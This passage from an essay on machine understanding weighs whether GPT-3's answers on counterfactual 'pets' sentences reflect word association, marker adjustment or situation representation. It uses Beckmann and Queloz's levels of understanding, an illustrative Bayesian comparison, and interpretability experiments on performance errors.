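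Mitchell and Krakauer want more than good answers, because they think human understanding rests on concepts, which they describe as internal models of things, situations and causes. Such models are compact, need little data and let people reason about cases that never happened. They also use Kyle Mahowald and colleagues' distinction between formal competence, the ability to produce fluent and grammatical language, and functional competence, the ability to understand and use language robustly in the real world. In 2022 they judged that language models had formal competence but lacked functional competence. van Dijk and colleagues thought this division needed more nuance. The pets test shows one difficulty with it, since recognising "if ... were" is a matter of form, but expecting the pets to get fish depends on working out the situation.

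Mitchell and Krakauer leave open the possibility that models have a new kind of understanding, based on correlations at a scale no person could manage. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) similarly suggest in *How LLMs Might Think* that if language models think at all, they probably do so purely by association. If they are right, showing that GPT-3 used associations would tell us how it thought, if it thought at all, but would not prove that it didn't think.

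Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, offer the definition that is easiest to apply to a grammatical contrast. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and they distinguish three levels according to what happens inside the model:

| Level | What the model has | What it could mean for the pets |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | one internal feature for many descriptions of the same thing | the same feature responds to "if they were", "had they been" and "were they to be" |
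| State of the world | connected facts, which it can update | a record that these pets are not vegetarians, which changes if the text corrects it |
| Principled | one procedure that covers a whole class of cases | the same steps lead from any counterfactual to the likely falsity of its antecedent |

The examples in the last column are new, but Beckmann and Queloz describe real cases at each level. Their case of principled understanding is a small network that learned addition with a modulus of 113, where numbers start again from 0 after 112, so that 55 + 71 = 13. At first it memorised the training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, it got nearly all the new ones right, and researchers found that it had learned to treat the numbers as rotations around a circle.

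They also say that sensitivity is not enough even for the conceptual level. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. It might have been a feature for bridges or landmarks in general, so they checked that its strongest responses were only to that bridge. They then amplified it, and Claude claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge. A feature for counterfactual marking should pass the same checks. It should not respond to "Last year the pets were vegetarians", which has the same verb form with its ordinary past meaning, and strengthening it should make the model less inclined to believe the antecedent. Millière adds another condition from the philosophy of representation, which is that the model must be able to represent things incorrectly. If an internal state is supposed to record that the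 pets are not vegetarians, the model should sometimes be in that state by mistake and err because of it.

Searle would not accept any of this as understanding, and Beckmann and Queloz don't prove him wrong, because they assume that understanding consists in grasping connections. Their account has the advantage that experiments can show whether a model meets it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, on accounts that require an internal model of the world, a language model with inadequate representations may lack understanding. On those accounts, correct behaviour would not be enough evidence of understanding, but evidence about mechanisms could be.

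### Comparing the explanations

Whether a representation is the best explanation of a response depends on the alternatives. A result supports an explanation to the extent that the explanation made the result more likely than its rivals did. Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic:

new probability = (old probability × likelihood) / (sum of the same products for all the explanations)

An explanation's likelihood is the probability of the result if that explanation is true. The rival explanations are the three mechanisms from the previous section: word association, marker adjustment and situation representation. The numbers below are illustrative, not from an experiment.

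Suppose that each mechanism starts with a probability of one third. If word association were the whole story, a difference between "if" and "because" could appear only by accident, so its likelihood is 0.05. The other two mechanisms both predict a difference, though not with certainty, and get 0.6 each. The new probability of a situation representation is:

(1/3 × 0.6) / (1/3 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.6) = 0.48

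Next, suppose the difference disappears when the researcher makes small changes to the wording. A situation representation should survive such changes, so the likelihood of this result is only 0.2 under that mechanism, compared with 0.5 under each of the others.

| | Word association | Marker adjustment | Situation representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Likelihood of the if/because difference | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
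| Probability after this result | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Likelihood of losing it after rewording | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Probability after both results | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

The first result nearly rules out association alone, but it doesn't favour either of the other two, because both predicted it equally well. Even a perfect score on thousands of pet sentences wouldn't have distinguished them. The rewording favours marker adjustment, by 0.5 to 0.2.

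Other reasonable choices give different answers:

| What changes | Word association | Marker adjustment | Situation representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Association almost always loses the difference (0.95) | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| The new wording is so awkward that a situation representation often fails too (0.4) | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Marker adjustment should survive rewording as well (0.2) | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
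| A sceptic starts with 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| An enthusiast starts with 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

The assumption about marker adjustment matters most for GPT-3. When Li, Yu and Ettinger added "rather than meat", the words "if" and "because" stayed in place. A simple rule tied to those words should have kept working, so one could argue that losing the difference counts equally against both mechanisms, and that the rewording therefore doesn't separate them either. The sceptic and the enthusiast end up disagreeing after the same results, which is roughly what has happened in the real debate.

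A better experiment would be more informative than further argument about these numbers. The barn test is worth running because its likely result depends on which of the rival mechanisms is at work. The model passes if it expects the pets in the meat-eaters' barn after "if" and in the other barn after "because". Suppose the probability of passing is 0.05, 0.1 and 0.7 under the three mechanisms. A pass would then move the probabilities of the mechanisms from 0.06, 0.67 and 0.27 to 0.01, 0.26 and 0.73, while a failure would move them to 0.07, 0.82 and 0.11.

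The calculation treats the mechanisms as mutually exclusive, but real models may use several at once. Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix of mechanisms", in which memorised text, crude shortcuts and general procedures operate side by side. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway promotes sports in general while another promotes basketball and suppresses the alternatives. GPT-3 may similarly have had both a weak representation of the pets' situation and a strong association between vegetarians and cabbages. We would then need to ask how much each contributed, and in which sentences.

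This kind of evidence also can't establish the last premise. A follower of Searle could assign a probability of 0.99 to the claim that GPT-3 represents situations and still deny that it understands anything. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports a similar conclusion by the philosopher O'Connor, that behavioural evidence alone can't decide whether models can take part in language games, Wittgenstein's term for the shared practices that give words their use.

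### Do errors count against competence?

Linguists don't count a slip of the tongue against a speaker's competence, because it is only a failure of performance. If we treat models the same way, GPT-3's preference for cabbages after "If the pets were vegetarians" might be weak evidence of what the model had learned.

Katzir objected that models, unlike tired people, can't recover with more time, but Millière suggests two rough equivalents of a lapse: an internal process that loses out to a competing one, and an internal record that is wrong on a particular occasion. Researchers can check for both. Millière describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether a network had recorded a noun as singular or plural. Where the network chose the wrong verb form, they shifted its activations slightly towards the correct grammatical number, and it chose correctly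 more often. The network had evidently been using an incorrect record of the noun's number.

Beckmann and Queloz give an example of competition. When models judge logical arguments, one part of the network handles the logical form correctly, but other parts that respond to the content can outweigh it. Models therefore accept a valid argument about apples being fruits more readily than an equally valid one about apples being "institutions".

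The same idea suggests a test for the pets example. A researcher could weaken the effect of "vegetarians" on the activations and leave "if" and "because" alone. If the model then chose fish after "if" and cabbages after "because", its earlier errors would be failures of performance, and it would deserve credit for the underlying competence. If it gave the same answer after both, there would be no sign of hidden competence. Without some such test, it is too easy to defend the model's errors by claiming that it really knows the difference.

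Critics sometimes make the opposite mistake of judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability, which Millière, borrowing Cameron Buckner's term, calls "anthropofabulation". They do this when they demand near-perfect scores from a model but dismiss people's mistakes as lapses. Many of Thompson and Byrne's participants didn't draw the expected inference from counterfactuals, but nobody concluded that they didn't understand English.

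The same score on the same sentences could mean different things for people and for models. We have much other evidence that an adult English speaker understands "if", so one odd answer in an experiment changes little. For GPT-3 in 2022, the experiment was a large part of the evidence. Mitchell and Krakauer add that a test can be a reliable sign of a wider ability in people but not in models, which may reach the same answers through correlations that no person could store. Starting with different expectations isn't a double standard, provided that a model can change them by doing well.

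Follow-up questions are one way to find out whether sensitivity reflects understanding. *Understanding Understanding* argues that an explanation is worth many separate answers, because it also covers similar questions that nobody asked. A person who chose "cabbages" could explain that they took the word "vegetarians" as a hint, and could then say whether the pets really were vegetarians. A model should have the same chance to explain its choice, and the tester should check that explanation against the model's later answers.

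If we excuse GPT-3 for choosing "cabbages" because of a lexical cue, we should also give less credit for right answers that a cue helped to produce, such as "prawns" after a sentence about a shellfish allergy. We should give most weight to passages where the cues favour a wrong answer and the model, or the person, still chooses the right one.
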